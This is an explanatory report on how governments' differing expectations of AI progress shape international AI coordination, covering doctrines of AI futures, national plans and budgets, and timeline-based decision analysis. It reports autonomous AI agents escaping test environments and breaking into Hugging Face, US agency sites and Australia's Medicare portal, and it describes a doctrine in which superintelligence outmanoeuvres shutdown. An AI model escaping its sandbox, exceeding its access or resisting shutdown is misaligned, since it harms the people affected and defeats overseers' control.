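# How differing national expectations of AI progress affect international coordination

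## What governments disagree about when they disagree about AI progress

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is the work governments do together to set common standards, share information about AI's dangers and, in the more ambitious proposals, limit what anyone may build. Serious efforts began in 2023. Since then governments have held a series of summits, brought the subject to the United Nations and commissioned joint scientific assessments, but they have agreed on few binding rules. One proposed explanation is that they are preparing for different futures. Some expect AI to transform the economy and the balance of power within a few years. Others hold the incremental view, that AI will spread and change society gradually, as electricity and computers did. A national expectation is the assumption about AI's pace and effects that a government acts on, which may differ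 from what its ministers say in public.

On 23 September 2026 Britain and the United States drew opposite conclusions about global AI governance from the same testimony. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the leading American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that people could lose control of AI. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports both governments' replies. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments could not ignore the company heads "because they are right", and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development", and opposed any new structure of global governance.

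A government can expect very capable AI and still see no need for joint controls, so disagreements about AI progress involve more than how soon powerful AI will arrive. The American record does not fit a simple split in which Britain expects powerful AI soon and the United States expects it late. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly that AI would now officially be called "super intelligence" and mocked people who say it will kill everyone. A speech is weak evidence of what a government plans for, and the United States has other reasons to resist outside rules because the leading companies are based there.

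### Four questions in one

Governments disagree about when AI will reach a given level of ability. A forecast of that date is called an AI timeline. The level people usually name is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Definitions vary, and the expected date depends on which one is used. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses AGI for systems that can automate most human tasks. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses it for AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks, which a system could achieve years sooner. Definitions aside, forecasts still differ widely. Among the statements that Amadori and colleagues collected, Altman thinks AGI will probably arrive before Trump's term ends in January 2029, while Andrew Ng, a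 prominent machine-learning researcher, thinks it is many decades away.

Governments can also disagree about how capable AI will become. It might level off near the ability of a skilled professional, or it might reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The term has been ambiguous since Trump's speech, because an American official who says "super intelligence" may now mean any AI, including chatbots.

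Governments also disagree about how quickly AI abilities turn into economic and military effects. Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, as AI that changes the economy, security or society on the scale of the industrial revolution, so AGI could exist for years before AI became transformative. Economic and military effects also need not arrive together. A hospital has to buy a product, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators before a new ability improves its work. An attacker can skip those steps, as the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026. Two months later, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents, programs that pursue a task without step-by-step direction, broke out of their testing environments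 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage came directly from a test and did not depend on businesses adopting the agents.

The Hugging Face break-in also bears on whether the people who build and run these systems can keep them doing what they should. Experts disagree about this more than about any date. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list of personal estimates of the chance that losing control of superintelligence ends in human extinction. The estimates range from zero, given by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, to above 95 percent, given by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the danger for decades.

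### Three doctrines

For most people, the answers to these questions are linked. Amadori and colleagues sorted published statements by researchers and company heads into three doctrines, which they call dominance, extinction and replacement.

People who hold the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence soon, some of them between 2026 and 2029, and believe that whoever builds it first will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. They expect AI systems to become able to do most of the work of AI research. Human researchers would then no longer limit progress, so even a small lead would grow at an increasing rate. The leader would use the same systems to develop coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. This would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could neutralise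 its rivals with little loss to itself and force every other AI programme to stop. This argument depends on the superintelligence obeying its operators.

Proponents of the extinction doctrine reject that one assumption and keep most of the rest. They expect companies to build superintelligence before anyone solves the alignment problem, the technical problem of making an AI act according to its operators' goals. Such a system would plan better than people and could outmanoeuvre attempts to shut it down. Or people might hand over control piece by piece, as armies and firms came to depend on systems they no longer dared to switch off. Either way, the loss of control would be permanent. In their view, the system need not be hostile to cause extinction, because almost any goal takes energy and computing power, and a system pursuing its own goal without regard for people would sooner or later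 take the resources they live on.

The replacement doctrine is the loosest of the three. Its proponents expect AI to do some or most of the tasks people do now, faster and more cheaply, but in a world that still has an economy and sovereign states. They worry about unemployment, extreme concentration of wealth, mass manipulation, and harmful decisions for which nobody is held accountable. Most of them also expect slower progress, and many think AGI will need scientific breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. Expecting slower progress does not define the group, though. Amadori and colleagues include essays by Altman and Amodei in it because both describe drastic automation that leaves the political and economic order intact.

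Amodei appears under all three headings. He has written that a temporary lead in AI could become a durable advantage, and he has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, a figure that includes deliberate misuse. The doctrines are better read as lines of argument that one person can combine than as camps. It also matters who drew them up, because two of the paper's authors work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, and the paper closes with a call for international mechanisms to curb the risks. The paper sorts statements by individual experts, so assigning a doctrine to a government is a further inference, which has to rest on what that government does.

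### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the fullest case for the incremental view. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label does not imply a small effect. They argue that a laboratory result changes the economy only after several stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products. People and firms adopt the products and learn to use them. Finally, organisations and laws adapt, which often requires many parties to act at once. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology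 although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

They therefore expect transformation to take decades, "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They point out that a startling new model would not weaken their view, nor would a disappointing one strengthen it. Most AI news therefore doesn't test the view, but fast change in jobs, output or institutions would count against it.

"AI as Normal Technology" makes a separate argument about safety. It holds that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is an incoherent idea, and that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment. For the remaining dangers it recommends resilience, meaning defences spread across society rather than placed at a single chokepoint, and it warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. One can accept the paper's forecast of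 slow economic effects without its view of safety, or the reverse. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that effects on employment will be slow, yet favours extraordinary government action because of cyber and biological risks. A finance ministry and a defence ministry in the same government could split the same way.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their position since 2025. In their guide, they argued that the framework would survive even AI that improves itself. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said it holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI automates AI research. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and called advanced AI transformative, but still held that people and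 organisations, more than the technology, set the pace of change.

Some economists expect much less. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, foresees a "nontrivial but modest" effect, mostly in certain white-collar sectors and over decades, according to Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor place their own expectations for labour near the aggressive end of economists' views.

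### The same timeline, different plans

| | When does very capable AI arrive? | How far does ability go? | How fast do effects follow? | Can people keep control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Within years | Superintelligence | Fast enough to make a small lead decisive | Yes, whoever builds it first |
| Extinction | Within years | Superintelligence | Fast | No |
| Replacement | Usually later, but some say within years | Wide automation, no war-winning technology | Varies; states and markets survive | Broadly yes |
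| Normal technology | Possibly soon; the date matters little | Well beyond today's AI, short of superintelligence | Over decades | Yes, without breakthroughs |

Governments can agree on how fast AI is progressing and still adopt very different policies. Suppose three governments all expect AGI in 2030. The first follows the dominance doctrine, so it spends heavily on its own laboratories, guards their secrets and tries to deny its rivals the chips they need. The second follows the extinction doctrine and wants every country, including itself, to stop short of superintelligence. The third takes the normal-technology view, so it retrains workers, reforms its regulators and sees little need for treaties.

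A common timeline would not by itself produce an agreement, and some shared beliefs make agreement harder. If two rivals both accept the dominance doctrine, each has a very strong reason to develop advanced AI first. Kapoor and colleagues notice a similar pattern in the public debate, where many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics believe that superintelligence will overcome social obstacles, but disagree about whether to hurry it or slow it down.

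Fisher and Severini doubt that better evidence alone will settle the disagreement. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and "skeptics", and they trace the split to beliefs that no test of a current model can check: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology advances along an accelerating curve. They also observe that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to be first. Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position since that study appeared in January 2025, which suggests that experience shifts people at least somewhat. However, they changed their view of how fast AI capabilities advance, while their view of how fast the effects will follow stayed about the same.

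### The international process since 2023

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable AI systems. The summit also launched what became the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies made voluntary safety commitments. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance pledged to maintain American dominance in AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. The commitments made at the next summit, in India in February 2026, were again voluntary.

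Meanwhile, a second International AI Safety Report appeared in 2026, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published scenarios for AI up to 2030. The UN also set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by Bengio, which published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in as the General Assembly opened in September 2026. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that year's general debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to United Nations figures cited by the Center on International Cooperation. The Security Council session at which Miliband and Kratsios spoke was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The United States and China disagree about global governance but reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. Amodei urged the Council to start with similarly narrow agreements that every country could support,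 such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Observers disagree about why so much talk has yielded so little. The usual explanation is that interests and values conflict, since European governments want to regulate the most capable models and Washington prefers light regulation. The Foreign Policy article grants that this plays a part, but argues that most accounts neglect disagreement over what AI is and how quickly and how deeply it will change things. It is unclear whether different expectations obstruct agreement or mostly accompany conflicts of interest that would block it anyway. It is also unclear whether expectations converge when scientists and international bodies offer governments a shared range of possible futures, or whether governments only gain wording that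 all of them can sign.

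## What governments expect, from their statements, plans and budgets

Judging whether differing expectations hinder agreement requires knowing what governments expect, which they seldom write down. None of the documents described below gives a probability of transformative AI by a stated year. Outsiders have to infer expectations from speeches, plans, laws and budgets, each of which can mislead.

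Leaders choose their words for an audience. A president who promises rapid progress may be courting investors or warning a rival, and one who plays it down may want to avoid frightening voters. National plans have to last for years and satisfy many ministries, so they tend to be vague on whatever the ministries dispute. Laws reflect the technology that legislators knew when they drafted them. Budgets are a more reliable guide, because money spent on one thing is not available for another, but governments fix them years ahead, and they leave out private spending. That omission matters most for the United States, where private investment in AI is about 23 times China's, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites. Modest federal spending on AI is therefore weak evidence of what Washington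 expects.

An expectation can shape policy even if it is wrong. Karl Mueller makes this point about preventive war in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if no AI could ever disarm a nuclear power in a single strike, a government might attack a rival it feared was close to building one that could. Knowing what governments believe therefore helps more in predicting their behaviour than knowing whether they are right.

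### The United States

The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) compares AI to the space race and predicts both an industrial revolution and an information revolution. That amounts to a forecast of transformative AI, though without a date. The plan contains nearly a hundred federal actions, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission, a later programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists infrastructure, chip manufacturing, open-source AI and worker retraining among the plan's subjects. Most of these would make sense whether AGI arrived in three years or thirty. The entry also lists model evaluations, national security assessments and measures against biological threats, which fit a shorter timeline.

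In 2026 American officials began to talk about specific models and specific months. In the spring Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a limited group of users. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the previous month's progress as "a step change in the power of one large language model". According to Fudan University, he said in May that he expected a "step-function jump" in the next models from Google and OpenAI, and that the government was discussing release schedules with both companies. His forecast was about the models' abilities in the near future rather than their economic effects, and it probably drew on what developers had told officials.

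On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that treated AI-driven hacking as urgent. It gave agencies 30 days to make the defence of federal networks a priority and 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, but they don't have to. The order states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence. The officials who set these deadlines evidently thought the danger was close, but they still relied on cooperation, either because they trusted the developers or because they cared more about speed.

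Trump had postponed the signing from May, and earlier drafts had set early access at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The cut to 30 days suggests an argument within the administration, or between it and the companies, but it is unclear whether they disagreed about how fast AI was moving or about how long a delay was tolerable.

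Decisions about chips are harder to reconcile with a belief that powerful AI is near. The Commerce Department reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are advanced but not the company's best. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said afterwards that it would be "dumb" to sell China the technology that gives America its edge, and members of Congress were working on a bill to tighten controls. The sales would be very hard to justify under the dominance doctrine, which holds that a small lead soon becomes decisive. Either the officials who approved them do not believe in that doctrine, or commercial interests, including the US government's share of the revenue, outweighed it.

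The US government responded to the summer's AI security incidents more with statements than with rules. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen 2026) lists several incidents besides the Hugging Face break-in, including OpenAI agents' access to websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. On 29 September about 20 executives and investors signed what the White House called a "morally binding" commitment. It encourages companies to install internal controls during training and to hire an outside auditor, whose reports go to a committee. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said this committee is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports. The administration concluded that companies should police themselves, although it had seen evidence that they could lose track of their own agents.

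On the same day, Trump signed the order that put his new name for AI into effect, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Görgen points out that the order defines "super intelligence" exactly as existing law defines AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found some agencies still writing "AI" in December and quoted Trump's remark that the technology "might be too super" at times. The renaming provides almost no evidence of the US government's expected timeline for AI progress.

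### China

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress adopted in March 2026, sets priorities to 2030. It covers general AI in half a sentence. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the planners promise to encourage several technologies, such as AI agents and robots, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". They give far more space to "AI+", a programme to use AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. They do expect "revolutionary advances in productivity", but from the use of AI across the economy. They also propose feasibility studies of very large computing clusters, which is cautious compared with what American companies are already spending.

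*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis of all 30 mentions of AI in the plan, interprets the half-sentence as deliberately careful and implying no near-term timeline. It also cautions that the Chinese term can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence", and need not carry the associations AGI has in English. The previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of research, so the new emphasis on deployment is a real change. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese business publication Caixin that appeared within weeks of the plan, found the government's tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the world's 28 highest-rated language models.

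China's expectations are subdued, but its timetable is fast. The AI+ action plan of August 2025 calls for AI to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, with "ubiquitous deployment" by 2035. *Beijing Just Dropped a Five-Year Plan, and AI Got Top Billing* (2026), a blog post, credits these figures to MERICS, a German research institute on China. It also puts the national science budget at $62 billion, 10 percent more than the year before. Chinese planners, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expect the gains to come from adoption, but they plan to achieve in ten years what Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. Penetration is a poor measure of transformation, though, because a factory that installs an AI assistant counts towards the target whether or not its output changes.

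A civilian economic plan may also understate what other parts of the state expect. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the plan promises "extraordinary measures" in AI and other frontier technologies. Its military chapters prioritise what the defence publisher Janes calls "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous weapons. A box on brain science, separate from the chapters on AI, proposes building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system". China is keeping several routes to general AI open. A race to AGI has become a driving force for American policymakers, who still argue hotly about Beijing's aims, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026).

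China's statements about the dangers of AI are broader than its rules. The plan provides for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response throughout an AI system's life, but the harms it lists are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. According to the newsletter, there is no sign that a comprehensive AI law is imminent. Others at the same political meetings went further than the plan. The industry minister said AI must "remain under the control of people", and Qi Xiangdong, who chairs a cybersecurity company and sits on China's top advisory body, warned that systems with superhuman abilities could escape control.

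Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing at first dismissed the AI model Mythos as American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. Within weeks, it grew worried that American companies would keep such systems to themselves while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks lay exposed to them. Lee also describes a standing argument between security hawks, who distrust American chips, and officials who want faster development. Beijing slowed purchases of H200 chips that its own AI companies wanted. A government convinced that general AI was a few years off and depended mostly on computing power would have had strong reasons to buy them. The slowdown could therefore mean that Beijing was not convinced of this, but fear of dependence explains it equally well. Fudan University's account also cites concern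 about tampering, because the chips must pass through the United States for testing.

### The European Union

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made the most specific forecast of any leader discussed here. At the Paris summit in February 2025, she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). By May she had dropped the hedge, saying that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", whereas "now we expect this to happen already next year", though she did not define human reasoning.

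Von der Leyen made the forecast in a speech about the EU budget, which EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, reprinted. She wanted a more flexible budget and used AI as an example of what planners cannot foresee. The existing budget dated from 2019 and 2020, with 90 percent of its funds allocated from the start and less than 4 percent left for flexible use. Because the forecast supported her case, the speech may overstate how firmly the Commission held it. The speech is also unusually plain evidence that budgets lag behind expectations of AI. The Commission's next budget proposal, worth €2 trillion and more flexible, covers 2028 to 2034, according to *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. On her forecast, AI would approach human reasoning two years before that money became available.

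In November 2025 more than 70 scientists asked her to retract the remark, which they called "AI hype" from technology companies, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. More than 200 had signed by the time Shrishak and Birhane published *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), which argues that the Commission takes its view of AI from American chief executives. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had asked for the documents behind the forecast. After about three months the Commission replied that it relied on its staff's professional knowledge and on published literature. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) names the four experts the Commission cited: Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Amodei, Altman and Huang run companies that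 profit when governments expect rapid progress.

This shows how the Commission formed its expectation, but not whether the forecast was right. Company heads benefit from optimistic forecasts, but they also see unreleased models. By the summer of 2026, AI agents were breaking into real systems on their own, and a forecast of rapid progress looked less like hype than it had a year earlier.

Von der Leyen's time horizon for AI changed in the meantime. In September 2025 she called AI leadership the mission of the next decade, according to MLex's *Making EU a leader in AI is mission of next decade* (2025). A year later, in her State of the Union address, she said company heads were telling governments it was time to slow down on self-improving AI, and "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too". Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union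 Means for Europe’s Tech Ambitions*, also report a change of industrial strategy. In 2025 the Commission had described European AI as essential to the continent's independence, but von der Leyen now said Europe need not build the most advanced models to profit from them.

Concern about self-improving AI took up only part of von der Leyen's address. Tomas Rudl's *„Wir wollen Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2026) emphasises her wish to see AI spread through all of society. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promises a meeting with the leading laboratories on how to "pace the frontier", and industrial initiatives in health, transport, farming, manufacturing and defence. As the normal-technology view holds, AI abilities can progress quickly while useful AI spreads slowly through industry. EU law is moving in a different direction from the speech. A package that simplifies parts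 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, took effect on 27 July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was deregulating.

### Britain and India

The British government measures AI progress directly through its AI Security Institute, which has tested leading models since 2023. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. Models completed half of its apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. These results cover a narrow set of skills under test conditions and don't establish that the trend will continue, but few governments have as good a basis for judging the pace of progress.

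British policy has been slower to respond. The governing Labour party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which ministers adopted in January 2025, is mostly about growth, and its best-known target is a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030. Officials have also published scenarios for AI in 2030 without choosing one. When Miliband replied at the Security Council in September 2026 that the company heads "are right", British law was still far from reflecting that view. As a foreign secretary who wants global standards, he also had a diplomatic reason to sound alarmed.

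India's documents fit the incremental view most closely. The government's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 conclude that India needs no separate AI law for now, and "innovation over restraint" is one of their principles. They list loss of control as a risk, but their practical measures rely on existing laws and voluntary commitments. The IndiaAI Mission, which ministers approved in 2024, has a budget of a little over 100 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years, much of it for computing power that Indian researchers and start-ups can share. A government that expected AGI by 2030 and wanted to build it would need to spend far more. But India may expect rapid progress elsewhere and have decided that using other countries' models is the best it can afford.

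### Smaller states

The same ambiguity applies to countries that do not expect to build leading models. The Netherlands launched an international AI strategy on 3 July 2026. According to dWealth News' *Has AI Changed the Global Order?*, the Dutch government described AI as "fundamentally reshaping the geopolitical landscape" and called reliance on non-European AI providers an economic and security weakness. It wants stronger European infrastructure, AI diplomacy and cooperation with like-minded countries. This language is as strong as anything from Washington, but reducing dependence on others would be worthwhile on almost any timeline for AI progress.

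Australia learned about AI risk when an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, its public health system, in June 2026. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident in September. For a country in that position, whether anyone will tell it about the next intrusion is a much more pressing question than how soon AGI might arrive.

### Words against commitments

| | What officials say about pace | What plans, laws and money assume | Where the two part |
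|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A new industrial revolution; big jumps between models | Urgent cyber defence; voluntary access to models; chip sales to China | Dramatic language, few obligations on companies |
| China | Little about dates; general AI as something to explore | Widespread use by 2030; several routes to general AI | Quiet language, fast adoption targets |
| European Union | From "next year" to "next decade" to slowing self-improving AI | Budgets fixed for seven years; a lighter AI Act | Forecasts change much faster than money or law |
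| Britain | Company heads' warnings "are right" | Close testing of models; investment for 2030; no binding law by the end of 2025 | Good evidence about pace, little law that reflects it |
| India | Loss of control is one risk among several | No separate AI law; shared computing power | Small gap; both fit gradual change |
| Netherlands | AI is reshaping geopolitics | Less reliance on foreign providers | Sweeping description, remedy that suits any timeline |

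If governments were ranked by how soon they expect change, their leaders' speeches would put the United States and the EU at the top and China near the bottom, while their adoption targets would put China near the top. Comparing one government's speeches with another's budget would suggest a difference in expectations that may not exist.

No known survey has asked officials in several countries the same question about when they expect AI to reach a given level, although one may exist. It would be much better evidence. The nearest substitute is a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 352 researchers replied. Respondents who had taken their first degrees in Asia gave an even chance of this within 30 years, compared with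 74 years for those who had taken theirs in North America. This runs against the common picture of impatient Americans and patient Chinese.

The result is too old to show what anyone expects now. It also covers researchers, whose opinions governments may not share, and groups them by where they studied, which is often not where they work. When Grace's group surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey. Expert opinion can shift that far in a year, whereas the EU's current budget has run since 2021.

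### Who knows what the newest models can do

Governments may also expect different things because they have seen different evidence. The June order gives the US government a way to test unreleased models and a say in which "trusted partners" get early access. The tests are classified, and the order does not provide for sharing the results with other countries. Bessent could forecast a jump in the next models from Google and OpenAI because his government was talking to both companies about them. An Indian or Dutch minister making the same forecast would have had to rely on published benchmarks, press reports and the companies' publicity.

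Even with privileged access, the American government has not been kept fully informed. OpenAI did not notice that its agents had accessed the two American agencies' websites, and researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered it. Australia waited longer to hear about the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI learned of it in August, according to Görgen, but notified the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A few days later, OpenAI published a list of incidents alongside its own reporting protocol and left this one out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning a joint standards body that would decide how companies should report incidents. If the body goes ahead without governments, companies will decide what most of the world learns about their failures.

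The clearest case came in December 2026 and concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to move to newer encryption faster. Britain heard about the discovery from the United States. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Britain's cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the finding was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

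Within one week, governments had very different evidence about how fast AI was advancing. The United States had heard from the companies that made the discovery. Britain had a briefing and specialists who could assess it. A government with neither had only a public statement, which left out everything it would need to check the claim. Such a government might reasonably suspect exaggeration, as Beijing did at first with Mythos, particularly because the companies gain from a reputation for powerful models. The United States could narrow this gap by sharing what it knows, but a rival would have reason to doubt a selective briefing, and a full one would reveal how to attack systems that people still use.

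In a collection she and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research organisation, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period may be the one before AGI, when states are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions. Secrecy about the strongest models lengthens that period. It also makes disagreements about the pace of AI progress harder to interpret, because a government that doubts rapid progress may have weighed the evidence and expect gradual change, or may not have seen the latest results.

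## How an expected timeline sets a government's priorities

Two governments with the same values can still rank policies differently if they expect transformative AI at different times. For example, a hypothetical measure costs 1 now and prevents a loss of 10 if transformative AI arrives within five years, but has no benefit if it arrives later. Government A thinks arrival within five years is 50 percent likely, so it expects a benefit of 5 and pays for the measure. Government B thinks it is 5 percent likely, so it expects a benefit of 0.5 and does not.

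The break-even probability is the measure's cost divided by the loss it averts, which here is 10 percent. Government A's estimate is above that and government B's is below it, so only A would buy the measure. If the loss is still 10, both would buy any measure costing less than 0.5 and refuse any costing more than 5. Their different timelines lead to different decisions only for measures costing between 0.5 and 5.

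A larger possible loss justifies acting at a lower probability. If the loss were 1,000, the break-even probability would fall to 0.1 percent and B would act too. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) applies this reasoning to preparing governments to regulate AI. It argues that even a 5 percent chance of a measure doing some good would repay its cost many times over, since the transition could be as large as the industrial revolution. It limits the argument to measures that cost taxpayers money without slowing innovation, because restrictions could forgo benefits as large as the harms they prevent. The argument is less help to a finance minister who has twenty such proposals and money for six, because if the stakes are high enough to justify all of them, the minister needs another way to rank them.

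Real estimates can fall on both sides of such a line. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked academic economists how likely a "rapid" scenario was, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median answer was 10 percent. A quarter of the economists said 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter said 20 percent or more. Even in that scenario, they forecast economic growth of only about 3.5 percent a year, against 2.5 percent in their forecasts overall. Karger and colleagues found that the economists' long-run forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy (the 10 in the example), and less because they disagreed about how soon it would come (the 50 percent).

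### Policy lead time and the value of waiting

Most measures take effect some time after a government adopts them, and this delay, called the policy lead time, can reduce their expected benefit. Suppose the measure takes three years to build, and A spreads its 50 percent probability evenly over the five years, at 10 points a year. If A starts today, the measure will be ready only for the fourth and fifth years, which together account for 20 points, so the expected benefit drops from 5 to 2. That still exceeds the cost. If A starts a year from now, the measure covers only the fifth year and just breaks even. If A waits two years, the measure will not be ready until the period ends. A therefore has about a year to decide, even though it thinks transformative AI may well be more than five years away.

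If A could count on three years of clear warning, it could safely wait and adopt the measure only if needed. Waiting would then be worth 1.8, which is a 20 percent chance of gaining 9, while starting today is worth 2 minus 1, or 1. If the warning sometimes comes too late, waiting is worth proportionately less, and the two choices are equal when the chance of a timely warning is about 56 percent. Below that, A should start now. B should wait in any case, because starting today would bring it an expected benefit of only 0.2.

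At the rate Britain's AI Security Institute measured in 2025, the hacking tasks that AI models can finish would become more than twenty times longer in three years. Officials who wanted three years' notice of a dangerous ability would have to recognise it when models could finish only tasks less than a twentieth as long. Winter and Bullock doubt that institutions do this well. They point out that epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu, and that the International Energy Agency kept predicting solar power would level off while it grew by about 25 percent a year. They also think governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers.

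The case for waiting is that early rules are often wrong and hard to remove. Winter and Bullock give the example of the American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to anticipate home taping and became mostly obsolete when personal computers spread. They propose building the ability to regulate early and writing the rules late. Governments could then prepare in advance while avoiding most of the risk of error. But this assumes that officials will use their new powers only when they should, which critics of regulation have no reason to accept without evidence.

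Economists who study risky technologies distinguish between learning that comes as time passes and learning that comes as people scale the technology up, which *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh, 2026) calls learning by waiting and learning by doing. A government that postpones its rules while companies carry on learns by doing and accepts the risk, whereas one that holds the technology back learns more slowly and gives up benefits in the meantime. Koh proves that a cap on how fast a technology may grow, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee, whichever way people learn. The regulator in Koh's model can bind the firm it regulates, but no government can bind every AI developer in the world.

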